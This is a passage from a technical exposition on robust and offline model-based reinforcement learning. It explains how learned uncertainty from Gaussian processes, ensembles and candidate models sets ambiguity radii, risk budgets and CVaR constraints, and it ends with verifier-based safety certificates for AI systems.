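Many recent results on robust MDPs use one fixed radius to represent possible changes in the environment between training and use, and more data do not reduce it. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, Shi and Chi (2022) use a KL set of fixed radius for these changes and subtract a separate data-scarcity penalty that shrinks as visits accumulate. Their data requirement grows in proportion to S and to 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy in the nominal model.

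Newer papers extend the fixed-radius theory to other settings. *ORVIT* (2025) covers a planner that collects its own data. For chi-square sets, the number of samples grows linearly with the radius, as it does for a planner that can query a simulator at any state-action pair. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove the first such guarantee for long-run average reward. It requires on the order of SA × t²/ε² samples, where t is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting the process, and it holds only if the radius is small enough.

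## Radii from the uncertainty of learned models

Camera images and joint readings from a robot almost never repeat exactly, so the visit count of any state would be 0 or 1. The planner could measure distance from the data instead, but as the warfarin records showed, that requires knowing which differences matter. Another option is a world model that estimates how wrong each of its predictions may be. Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks and sets of candidate models all provide such estimates, which the planner can turn into a radius.

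### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing data, the planner chooses a prior, which describes how large the unknown function tends to be and how similar its values are at nearby inputs. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, describe the usual choice for the covariance of the function's values at two inputs z and z′:

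K(z, z′) = v × exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2η)).

Here v is the prior variance, and √η is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. After observations with noise variance σ², the variance of the prediction at z is

V(z) = v − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z),

where k(z) lists the covariances between z and the recorded inputs, and the matrix K lists those among the recorded inputs. The subtracted term is what the planner has learned from the data. Far from the data, every entry of k(z) approaches zero, so the variance returns to v and stays there.

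Suppose the shop has observed demand once, at 10 euros, and uses a Gaussian process to model demand's departure from a fixed trend. With a prior standard deviation of 20 units (v = 400), η = 4 and σ = 2, the standard deviation of the prediction is as follows.

| Price in euros | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

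An error in the predicted mean shifts the whole distribution of demand by the same amount, so the planner can use β√V(z) as a Wasserstein radius, where β is a safety factor. Unlike the Lipschitz radius, this radius stops growing.

A flat radius can fail if the predicted cost keeps falling where the radius no longer grows. In the earlier machine example, the predicted cost fell from 6 at setting 4 to 0 at setting 10, while the true cost rose to 12. If a Gaussian process describes the departure from this trend with a prior standard deviation of 2, and β is 2, the radius never exceeds 4. The worst-case cost at setting 10 is then at most 4, so the optimizer chooses that setting. A prior standard deviation of 6 would allow a radius of 12, just enough to include the true cost. The planner therefore has to judge the largest possible departure from the trend, whereas the Lipschitz rule required judging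 a rate.

The variance formula contains the recorded inputs but not the outcomes, so surprising outcomes widen the radius only if they change v, η or σ, which users typically fit to the same data. Scampicchio and colleagues also describe bounds that hold at every input at once, which optimization requires. But the right β for these bounds depends on properties of the true function that are usually unknown, so practitioners tend to choose it by rule of thumb.

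### Ensembles

Gaussian processes require much more computation as datasets grow, and most world models for robots and games are neural networks. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that a single network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The common remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights, and often on different random samples of those records. The networks all have to fit the data where it is plentiful, but they extrapolate differently elsewhere.

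For example, five networks might predict demands of 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101 at 9 euros, and of 25, 40, 50, 60 and 75 at 15 euros. One measure of disagreement is the largest gap between any two predictions, which is 2 at 9 euros and 50 at 15 euros. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this measure to decide where to stop relying on the model. Without that safeguard, its method performed worse than the policy it was supposed to improve.

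Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, measure disagreement by the variance among five predictions for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. As the model predicted further ahead, the variance rose along with the prediction error. This supports using disagreement to rank predictions by reliability, but it does not establish containment, because the true outcome can lie outside the range of all five predictions.

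### Sets spanned by candidate models

A group of models can also define an ambiguity set directly, without a separate radius. The set consists of all mixtures of the models' predictions. Let p₁, …, p_K be the next-state distributions that K candidate models predict for an action. A mixture gives them weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1, and the expected value of the next state is then

w₁ × E₁ + … + w_K × E_K,

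where E_k is the expected value under candidate k. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the most pessimistic candidate.

Suppose the value of the next state under three candidate models is 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 after a familiar action, and 2, 5 and 9 after an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar action has a higher average (5.3 against 5.1) but a lower worst case (2 against 5.0). The ambiguity set widens as the models' predictions differ more, and shrinks to a single distribution where they are identical.

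*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires* (Zhao, Raut and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to decide which power lines to shut off in dangerous weather. In the model, a line in the fire zone is more likely to fail the more power it carries, so the candidates' predictions depend on the action. If the candidates differ only in how strongly load affects the chance of failure, their predictions match for an idle line and differ most for a heavily loaded one. The resulting policy cost less than a baseline that optimized each hour separately and ignored uncertainty, but this comparison does not show how much of the saving came from the ambiguity set.

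*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for problems with infinitely many states. It needs only samples from each candidate model, on the order of 1/ε² of them to reach an accuracy of ε, apart from any error in approximating the value function. Unlike earlier methods, it puts no special limit on the discount factor or the size of the ambiguity set. The candidates can be versions of one simulator, for instance with low, normal and peak customer demand. Their predictions then differ wherever that setting matters, whether or not there is data there. For the set to be wider where data is scarce, the planner has to fit the candidates to data, as in an ensemble.

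The main version applies one set of weights to all actions in a state, which avoids some needless pessimism. In the earlier example with two actions, exactly one of which leads to the good state, using a separate ambiguity set for each action gave every policy a worst-case value of 0. If the two candidate models are the two possible arrangements and their weights are shared across actions, choosing each action with equal probability reaches the good state half the time under any mixture, so the worst-case value of this policy equals its true value, 2.4.

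### Penalizing the reward

Many methods subtract a penalty from the reward instead of searching an ambiguity set. The best-known example is Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, who replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The justification has three steps.

1. A policy's value in the model differs from its real value by the sum, over the path that the model predicts, of γ times the error in the expected value of the next state.
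2. That error is at most c times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. For the Wasserstein distance, c is the Lipschitz constant of the value function. For total variation and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 1/(1 − γ).
3. If u is at least that distance for every state and action, subtracting λu with λ = γc gives a value no higher than the real one.

The resulting policy's return is therefore at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's predicted path. As in the earlier guarantees, large model errors off that path don't weaken the bound as long as u is an upper bound on them.

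The theoretical λ penalizes model error heavily. With total variation and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so a model error of 0.01 cancels almost all the reward of the best possible step. In practice, users tune λ by hand.

The penalty equals a worst case over transition distributions only under certain conditions. For a Wasserstein ball of radius u(s, a), the penalized and robust problems are the same wherever the Lipschitz bound is exact.

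For total variation, the penalty usually exceeds the worst-case loss. Suppose values range from 0 to 10 and the model predicts a next state worth 5. Within a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution moves 10% of the probability to a state worth 0, which lowers the expected value by 0.5. The penalty is based on a loss of 1, which would be correct if the next state were worth 10.

If the uncertainty is about rewards instead of transitions, the match is always exact. When the true reward may lie anywhere within λu(s, a) of the predicted reward r, the worst case is r − λu. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) studies sets that limit the combined error of all the rewards in a state, where the worst case adds a penalty on the policy itself. With the Euclidean norm, this penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the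 actions, much as the fixed-radius penalty favoured an equal split in the portfolio example.

Yu and colleagues had no estimate u that met the condition in step 3. Each network in their ensemble predicted a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and they used the largest of these standard deviations, noting that this choice "lacks theoretical guarantees". A predicted standard deviation mainly measures randomness in the world, so a road with well-documented random delays would get a large penalty, while an untried road would get none if every network confidently predicted no delay. Later work replaced this estimate with measures of disagreement among the networks, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) recounts. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026)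 still uses the original estimate, while acknowledging that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics away from the data.

The penalty already helped in 2020 on tasks that required behavior not found in the data. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to jump while running, using records of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run. The policy scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809.

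The results of later experiments depended heavily on λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies for ANYmal D earned high rewards inside the model but failed outside it, where the robot often collided or couldn't walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies were too cautious. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) repeated the sweep over λ with their own data in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* and tested the policies in a simulator. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. As λ grew, the gap between imagined and simulated return shrank, and so did the imagined reward. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a policy is good, because a robot that stands still is also easy to predict.

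### Training the model as an adversary

The shared-budget set of Uehara and Sun limits the model's error only on average over the recorded data and does not constrain the model elsewhere. A planner who could find the worst model in this set would need no estimate of uncertainty. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) turns this idea into a practical algorithm that alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise its value in the model. The second changes the model to lower that value, by making low-value next states more likely, while still fitting the recorded transitions. The need to fit these transitions limits how pessimistic the model can become where there are data, but little limits it elsewhere.

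RAMBO did well on the benchmarks of its time, but Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, found that its adversarial part was hard to control. The original weight on that part was 0.0003. On one dataset, weights from 0 to 0.005 gave similar value estimates, so the adversary had almost no effect, but at 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell without limit.

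Their replacement, ROMI, starts from a Wasserstein set of transition models. For each recorded next state, it samples states within distance ξ and finds the lowest value among them. The model learns to predict next states with about that value. A second network reweights the training data so that the model also keeps predicting the real transitions. On the same dataset, training remained stable for every ξ from 0.01 to 10, and a larger ξ gave lower value estimates, as intended.

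The benchmark results below are total scores. For each D4RL dataset, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Source of caution | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROMI | Lowest value near each next state | 953.5 | 472.2 |
| Count-MORL | Estimated visit counts | 927.5 | – |
| MOBILE | Disagreement about values | 857.7 | 456.4 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial model | 804.1 | 382.8 |
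| MOPO | Predicted standard deviation | 769.6 | 258.1 |
| CQL | Low value estimates, no world model | 709.1 | 466.3 |

ROMI clearly improves on RAMBO. It leads Count-MORL by about two points per dataset and, on NeoRL, leads CQL by less than one. All methods trained for one million steps, although MOBILE's own paper used three million.

ROMI is also less conservative than its definition suggests. A Wasserstein set limits only the average distance that probability moves, but ROMI moves no next state by more than ξ. If a robot walks 10 cm from the edge of a cliff and ξ is 2 cm, ROMI's worst case never includes a fall, whereas a Wasserstein ball of radius 2 cm includes distributions that put up to 20% of the probability over the edge.

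ξ is also the same for every recorded state and action, and no explicit set covers unrecorded ones. Qiao and colleagues rely on the networks to extend the caution to unfamiliar regions. RAMBO's underlying set, by contrast, becomes unlimited where there are no data. A planner worried about unfamiliar actions would want this, but it is also why RAMBO's value estimates could collapse.

### Sets of value estimates

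A planner can also apply the ambiguity set to the long-term values of actions instead of the distribution of the next state. SAC-N trains N networks to predict these values and uses the lowest prediction for each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this amounts to taking the worst case over a box, in which every action can have its lowest value at the same time. They propose tighter sets, such as the set of all mixtures of the networks' predictions or an ellipsoid that accounts for correlations between the errors for different actions.

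If one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0 and another estimates them as 0 and 10, an even mix of the actions has a worst-case value of 0 over the box and 5 over the set of mixtures of the two networks' estimates. Separate and shared weights for candidate models differ in the same way.

Chenreddy and Delage also test records from cautious or risk-seeking decision-makers. If an operator always replaces machines early, even a very large dataset contains no worn machines, so what happens to them remains unknown. Their method did better than ensemble-based methods on these tests. Their method can also replace the ensemble with a single network that takes a random number as an extra input and gives a different prediction for each number. They warn that, without a prior or some other safeguard, training can make all these predictions identical, which shrinks the set to a point.

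### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the uncertainty estimate is itself learned. It can be wrong far from the data, just where the planner needs it, and an optimizer will then favor actions for which the estimate is too low.

An uncertainty estimate can be right about most unfamiliar actions and still fail for the one the optimizer chooses. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, all true costs were 0, and 100 unfamiliar actions had prediction errors three times as large as the rest. Suppose the uncertainty estimate is high for 90 of these, so the penalty rules them out, but is as low for the other 10 as for familiar actions. Those 10 make up about 1% of the remaining actions, yet the optimizer picks one of them about 78% of the time.

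A penalty also cannot guarantee a correct ranking of policies. The central lemmas of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* apply to any two value functions, so the result about reversed rankings on large sets of policies also covers a model with a penalized reward. The lower bound on the real value still holds when rankings are reversed, but only if u is large enough everywhere.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict the output of a fixed image encoder in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. They tested how well disagreement among the networks tracked the error in the block's predicted position. Under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 one step ahead, but it fell to 0.22 by the 15th step of an imagined sequence. The results below show the effects of changing the conditions, as multiples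 of the values without the change.

| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar actions, 10 steps ahead | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Slippery floor, 1 step ahead | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction raised midway, 1 step ahead | 1.45 | 1.07 |

A change of lighting, which doesn't affect the block, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor, compared with 5% when nothing had changed.

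The slippery floor is a change in the world, and an estimate based only on familiar-looking states and actions could not predict it. The test with unfamiliar actions is closer to the planner's problem. Disagreement rose in that test, but much less than the error did, so a radius that was right for familiar actions would be too small for unfamiliar ones.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure on the slippery floor to the networks' failure to use information about motion. Removing all signs of motion from the input changed the one-step error by at most a few percent, even when the block was sliding. All three networks shared this flaw, so it did not make their predictions differ. The study covers one task, and its networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, although that model did not use motion either.

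Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found another way disagreement can mislead. They studied models similar to Dreamer, a widely used system that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. Predictions that started in an unfamiliar state tended to drift back towards familiar internal states. Disagreement then fell while the true error stayed high, and where the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated returns. In models that directly predict physical quantities such as joint angles, predictions from unfamiliar states became unstable instead, and disagreement stayed high. Khan and Šiljak saw no such drift in their model, so the drift may depend on the architecture.

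*RENEW* provides more favourable evidence. It used an ensemble's uncertainty to decide where a maze model should learn from 1,600 preference labels. This reduced both error and uncertainty more than ordinary fine-tuning did. However, the method helps only where the estimated uncertainty is high, and sends no labels to areas where the model is confidently wrong.

### Calibration, distance and priors

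One reply to the objection is to calibrate the estimate against held-out outcomes. But multiplying every radius by a factor leaves a radius of zero unchanged, and adding a constant increases the radius equally for familiar and unfamiliar actions. The calibration guarantee also requires the new conditions to resemble the held-out ones, as Guo's experiments showed. The prediction errors a robot observes while acting can reveal a change that disagreement does not. On the slippery floor, the difference between the predicted and observed image features doubled, but the robot could measure this only after it had taken the action.

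A second reply is to use distance from the training data, measured in a network's features. In Kim and Sreenath's HalfCheetah experiment, this distance tracked the prediction error much more closely than disagreement between networks did. It also doesn't depend on whether several networks extrapolate differently. But it fails if the features make an unfamiliar situation look familiar, as in the drift that Berger and colleagues describe, or if the relevant difference isn't visible. For example, a floor may look the same in a photograph whether or not it is slippery. Khan and Šiljak suggest using networks that infer such properties from recent motion, as some walking robots already do from about half a second of data.

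Priors are a third option. In a Gaussian process, the prior guarantees that uncertainty rises away from the data, but only up to the prior level. For ensembles, one technique adds a different fixed random function to each network, so that their predictions tend to differ where there are no data to correct them. Khan and Šiljak doubt that this would have helped on the slippery floor, because random functions cannot restore information that the networks do not use, but they did not test it.

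*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 candidate models and allows a prior over them, but notes that planners often lack the knowledge to specify one. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also treats the whole model as uncertain, and criticizes penalties applied to each state and action in isolation. Neither approach helps if all the candidates share the same error.

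A planner can also compute two radii, for example from disagreement and from distance, and use the larger one. The set then misses the truth, leaving an error the optimizer can exploit, only for actions where both radii are too small. The planner also becomes more cautious about every action for which either radius is large, and it gains little protection if both estimates depend on the same features.

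## How widening sets use up a risk budget

When a planner minimizes worst-case cost, a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the penalty for a wide ambiguity set. A chance constraint rules out this trade by limiting the probability of a bad event to a budget, α. The model's predicted risk uses up part of this budget, and the set's radius uses up another part.

Let p̂(x) be the probability of the bad event under the nominal distribution, and let ρ(x) be the total variation radius for action x. The worst distribution in the set moves ρ(x) of the probability from harmless outcomes to the harmful one. The limit therefore holds for every distribution in the set if

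p̂(x) + ρ(x) ≤ α.

An action whose radius exceeds α fails this test even if the model's estimated risk, p̂(x), is zero, the lowest value it can take.

### What a 1% limit costs in data

With ten states, four actions and a 5% chance that some set misses the truth, the count-based radius in the warehouse example is 9% after 1,000 steps at the packing station without a breakdown. The station therefore fails even a 5% limit. A 1% limit requires over 83,000 visits to the state-action pair, all without a breakdown. If the recorded breakdown rate is 0.5%, only half the budget is left for the radius, and the requirement rises to about 334,000 visits.

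Much of this budget use comes from protecting against errors in the probability of every possible event, although the constraint concerns only one. If the planner names the bad event in advance and it does not happen in n independent trials, the planner can rule out any probability p for which (1 − p)^n is very small, as with the breakdown rate at the packing station. The table compares the two methods for a guarantee that covers all 40 state-action pairs at once.

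| Limit α | Clean trials per pair, count-based radius | Clean trials per pair, direct bound on one event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 83,600 | 666 |
| 0.1% | 8.4 million | 6,700 |
| One in a million | 8.4 trillion | 6.7 million |

The count-based requirement grows with 1/α², and the direct one with 1/α. No method that relies only on trials of the action can improve on the 1/α rate. An action that causes harm 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of causing none in 298 trials, so a planner who wants 95% confidence that a single action causes harm less than 1% of the time needs at least 299. If the action does cause harm 1% of the time, those trials cause about three harmful events on average. For rare, irreversible harms, a guarantee has to rest on something besides trials of the action, such as physical knowledge or evidence from similar actions.

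The budget also has to cover the chance β that the set misses the truth. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2020), in *Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control of Markovian Switching Systems*, work out how much this costs. If the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − β, and the constraint holds over the set with limit α̂, the bad event stays away with probability at least (1 − α̂)(1 − β). The planner therefore has to use the stricter limit

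α̂ = (α − β) / (1 − β).

With α = 5% and β = 1%, this leaves 4.04% for the constraint. In the warehouse, a 5% chance that some set misses the truth already exceeds a 1% budget. Reducing that chance to 0.1% leaves 0.9% for the constraint and raises the count-based requirement from 83,600 visits to about 163,000. This guarantee averages over all the records the planner might have collected, so it doesn't give the probability that the set built from the actual records contains the truth.

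### Limits based on the mean and variance

Many world models predict a mean and a standard deviation instead of a probability for each outcome. Let μ(x) and σ(x) be these predictions for a loss Z that must not exceed b. Over all distributions with this mean and standard deviation, the chance constraint holds exactly when

μ(x) + σ(x) × √((1 − α)/α) ≤ b.

To derive this, take any margin t > 0 and any number u ≥ 0. If Z exceeds μ by at least t, then (Z − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². The average of (Z − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability of such a loss is at most

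(σ² + u²) / (t + u)².

The bound is smallest at u = σ²/t, where it equals σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting that equal to α gives t = σ√((1 − α)/α). No tighter bound is possible, because a two-outcome distribution reaches this one. In that distribution, the loss is t above the mean with probability α and slightly below the mean otherwise.

The table compares this factor with the one for a normal distribution.

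| Limit α | Factor for any distribution | Factor for a normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.645 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 3.09 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 4.75 |

Dropping the assumption of a normal distribution makes the margin 2.6 times as wide at a 5% risk level and about 210 times as wide at one in a million. The guarantee for very rare events therefore depends almost entirely on what the planner assumes about the tail.

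The action enters through σ(x), which can combine ordinary randomness with the model's uncertainty, such as the variance of a Gaussian process. Suppose medicine spoils after 8 hours of delay, α is 5%, and random delays have a standard deviation of 1 hour on each of two roads. The model predicts a mean delay of 2 hours on the familiar road, with an uncertainty of 0.5 hours, and 1 hour on the unfamiliar road, with an uncertainty of 2 hours. The variances add, so σ is about 1.1 for the first road and 2.2 for the second. The left-hand side of the constraint is 6.9 hours for the familiar road, which passes, and 10.7 hours for the unfamiliar one, which fails. With the normal factor, both roads pass, and a planner who wants the shortest predicted delay takes the unfamiliar one.

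Adding the variances can understate the risk when the firm makes many trips, because an error in the predicted mean is the same on every trip, while random delays differ. A combined risk of 5% could therefore mean a 5% chance that the medicine spoils on all of them. The planner can instead give the mean its own tolerance, as Rahimian and Mehrotra do in a set that also lets the standard deviation differ from its predicted value. If the tolerance is twice the model's uncertainty, the familiar road comes to 2 + 1 + 4.36 = 7.4 hours and the unfamiliar one to 1 + 4 + 4.36 = 9.4 hours. The ranking is the same, but the 5% limit now holds for each trip as long as the true mean lies within the tolerance.

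### Conditional value-at-risk

A chance constraint counts a delay of 9 hours and a delay of 100 hours as the same violation. It also tends to make the optimization problem hard, because the set of permitted actions can be nonconvex. Many planners instead use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst α of cases. Keeping CVaR at or below b is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. If the loss exceeded b in more than α of cases, all of the worst α of cases would exceed b, and so would their average.

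This substitution usually adds some caution. For a normal distribution and α = 5%, the factor in front of σ rises from 1.645 to 2.06. It adds none for the mean-variance set, because the highest CVaR over that set is also μ + σ√((1 − α)/α). The two-outcome distribution above again gives the worst case.

CVaR also makes Wasserstein sets usable for safety limits. The Lipschitz bound does not apply to the 0-or-1 quantity inside a chance constraint, but a version of it does apply to CVaR. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L and the Wasserstein radius is ε(x), then

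worst-case CVaR ≤ nominal CVaR + L × ε(x)/α.

The radius is divided by α because CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of cases, so a shift of probability mass within that fraction counts 1/α times as much. At α = 5%, each hour of radius adds 20 hours to the worst-case CVaR. If the worst 5% of delays on a familiar road average 5 hours and the radius is 0.1 hours, the bound is 7 hours, within the limit of 8. If the worst 5% on an unfamiliar road average 4 hours but the radius is 0.5 hours, the bound is 14 hours, which exceeds the limit. At α = 1%, the multiplier is 100, so even small radii use up the allowance.

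### Adding up the risk of a plan

A plan with many steps has to share one budget among them. Let ρ(s, a) be the total variation radius for action a in state s, and suppose that every set contains the truth. The probability of harm under the plan is then at most

predicted probability of harm + sum over steps of the expected ρ(s, a),

where the expectation is over the states that the model predicts the plan will visit.

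We can show this by imagining the model and reality running side by side from the same starting state. While the two are in the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that the next states differ with probability at most ρ(s, a). The probability that they separate at a given step is then at most the expected radius at that step, and the probability that they ever separate is at most the sum of these expected radii. If they never separate, harm occurs in reality only if it occurs in the model. The planner can calculate the whole bound from the model and the radii.

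Suppose the budget is 5% and a robot can take a familiar route or a shortcut. Each step of the familiar route has a predicted risk of 0.1% and a radius of 0.1%. Each step of the shortcut has a predicted risk of 0.05%, but two of its steps are unfamiliar and have a radius of 3%.

| | Familiar route | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 20 | 10 |
| Predicted risk | 20 × 0.1% = 2% | 10 × 0.05% = 0.5% |
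| Sum of the radii | 20 × 0.1% = 2% | 2 × 3% + 8 × 0.1% = 6.8% |
| Worst-case risk | 4% | 7.3% |
| Worst-case risk with a fixed radius of 0.1% | 4% | 1.5% |

With the fixed radius, both routes stay within the risk budget and the shortcut looks much safer. With radii that reflect the data, the shortcut exceeds the budget. If it had only one unfamiliar step instead of two, its total would be 4.4%, which is within the budget. For the shortcut to meet the budget with both unfamiliar steps, the radius for each would have to fall from 3% to 1.85%. Under the square-root rule for counts, that takes about 2.6 times as many trials of each step.

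Each familiar step adds 0.2% to the risk, so a route of more than 25 familiar steps exceeds the budget through length alone. A radius of 0.1% is also hard to achieve, because the count-based formula requires 8.4 million visits. If each step can only succeed or cause the harm in question, the direct bound requires far fewer trials, limiting a step's total risk to 0.2% after about 3,300 trials without harm.

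The sum can overstate the worst-case risk because it treats every departure from the model as harm. Suppose the planner knows that an unfamiliar step cannot cause harm directly. At worst, the step takes the robot somewhere unexpected, from which the risk of later harm is at most 20%. Each unfamiliar step then uses up 20% of 3%, or 0.6%, and the worst-case risk of the shortcut falls from 7.3% to 2.5%. A way of recovering from surprises therefore reduces the worst-case risk as much as a large amount of data would.

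### Controllers that leave a margin

Control engineers have built such margins into working controllers, mostly through model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) describes an influential early design. The controller uses a Gaussian process to learn the errors of a simple physical model, predicts how uncertainty grows along the plan, and stays away from each boundary by a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. The margin therefore widens when a plan enters conditions with little data.

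For a simulated underwater vehicle, the multiple was 2, which corresponds to a 2.28% risk per constraint if the errors are normal. By the formula above, the risk could be as high as 20% for other distributions with the same mean and variance. Hewing and colleagues approximate the predicted states as normal, though they generally aren't, "at the cost of strict guarantees". Their controller also treats the model's errors at successive steps as largely independent, so they partly cancel. But if the model underestimates friction at one step, it probably does so at the next, and the errors add up.

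Hewing and colleagues also raced miniature cars on a real track. Over 20 laps, the controller without the Gaussian process had several small collisions. The cautious controller, which used the Gaussian process, drove more consistently and cut the average lap time from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds. Much of this improvement came from better predictions, since the average model error fell by more than half. The safety margin was thin. It covered one standard deviation, which guarantees only a 39% chance of containing a two-dimensional normal error, and it applied to only the first 20 of 30 planned steps.

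*Learning-Based Distributionally Robust Motion Control with Gaussian Processes* (Hakobyan and Yang, 2020) adds an explicit ambiguity set to a Gaussian process controller. A simulated car predicts where other vehicles will go and limits the CVaR of a collision over a Wasserstein set around that prediction. When another vehicle turned abruptly, the version without an ambiguity set collided, while the robust versions completed the lap. But the set's radius was the same at every step, and raising it by 38% raised the total cost by 43%.

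In *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, Wu and Ning (2025) let the ambiguity set depend on the state. They consider disturbances with several patterns, such as wind that varies from place to place. A mixture of Gaussian processes gives each pattern a weight, a mean and a variance at the current state. The set contains all mixtures of distributions that have these weights and means, have variances no larger than those given, and keep the disturbance within a known limit. The controller keeps the worst-case CVaR of crossing each boundary at or below zero.

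The controller was tested in two simulations, each with 50 runs of 30 steps. The cost combines distance from a target with control effort.

| Experiment | Cost relative to a robust Gaussian process controller | Cost relative to planning for the worst disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-dimensional numerical system | 17% lower (66.06 against 79.74) | 26% lower (66.06 against 89.22) |
| Simulated quadrotor landing in wind | 4% lower | 5% lower |

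The Gaussian process controller in the comparison was itself distributionally robust, so the 17% and 4% mainly reflect the benefit of modelling several patterns instead of one. Wu and Ning argue that the lower cost comes from removing needless caution. They may be right, but they do not report violation rates for either experiment, so it is unclear whether their controller also crossed the boundaries more often.

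The permitted risk was also high, with a tolerance of 20% at each time step rather than over the whole flight. If violations occurred independently at that rate, a run of 30 steps would contain six on average. The CVaR constraint also applies separately to each of the quadrotor's eight boundaries, so the combined risk at one step could exceed 20%.

The set discourages unfamiliar actions less than its dependence on the state suggests. The controller evaluates the set at the current state, before choosing an action, so the set is the same for every available action. For later steps, the controller uses a fixed margin based on the largest possible disturbance. An action that leads into a poorly modelled region therefore gets no wider margin than one that stays in a familiar region. The set also fixes the mean disturbance at the predicted value, so any error in that prediction puts the true distribution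 outside the set.

### Certificates for AI systems

A risk budget also appears in a proposal for certifying AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing cannot provide strong enough guarantees for highly capable systems, because testers can miss failures and conditions change after deployment. They propose three components:

- a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world;
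- a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, for example as a limit on the probability of harm;
- a verifier that proves, or at least bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the formal definition, the world model returns an ambiguity set for each state and action. This is the set of probability distributions P(s, a) in a robust Markov decision process. The verifier would calculate the highest probability of harm over the distributions in these sets. With a 5% limit on that probability, it could certify the familiar route above but would refuse the shortcut. If each set were a single distribution, or had the same small radius everywhere, the verifier would certify the shortcut too, and the proof would be formally correct.

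The proof covers only what follows from the world model. It cannot establish containment, which depends on how the sets were built. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are often confidently wrong in novel situations. They suggest inferring a distribution over many candidate models, having experts audit the models, or, most ambitiously, proving that a model is a sound simplification of known physical laws. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a 2026 vision paper, also proposes learned models that a verifier can analyse, and cites work on models whose simplifications have a measurable error. Such an error could serve as a radius if it held for each action and not just on average. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

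A common objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that accurate models are possible.

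The paper gives a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, so a plan that the verifier proves safe stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step plan below 0.1%, ε has to be about one in a million. Even in a world as small as the warehouse, count-based sets would need 8.4 trillion visits to each state-action pair to reach that level. Sets that accurately reflect missing data would therefore leave most long plans uncertified. Certifying such plans requires much stronger knowledge of how the system works, which is more realistic for an engineered machine than for an economy or a group of people.

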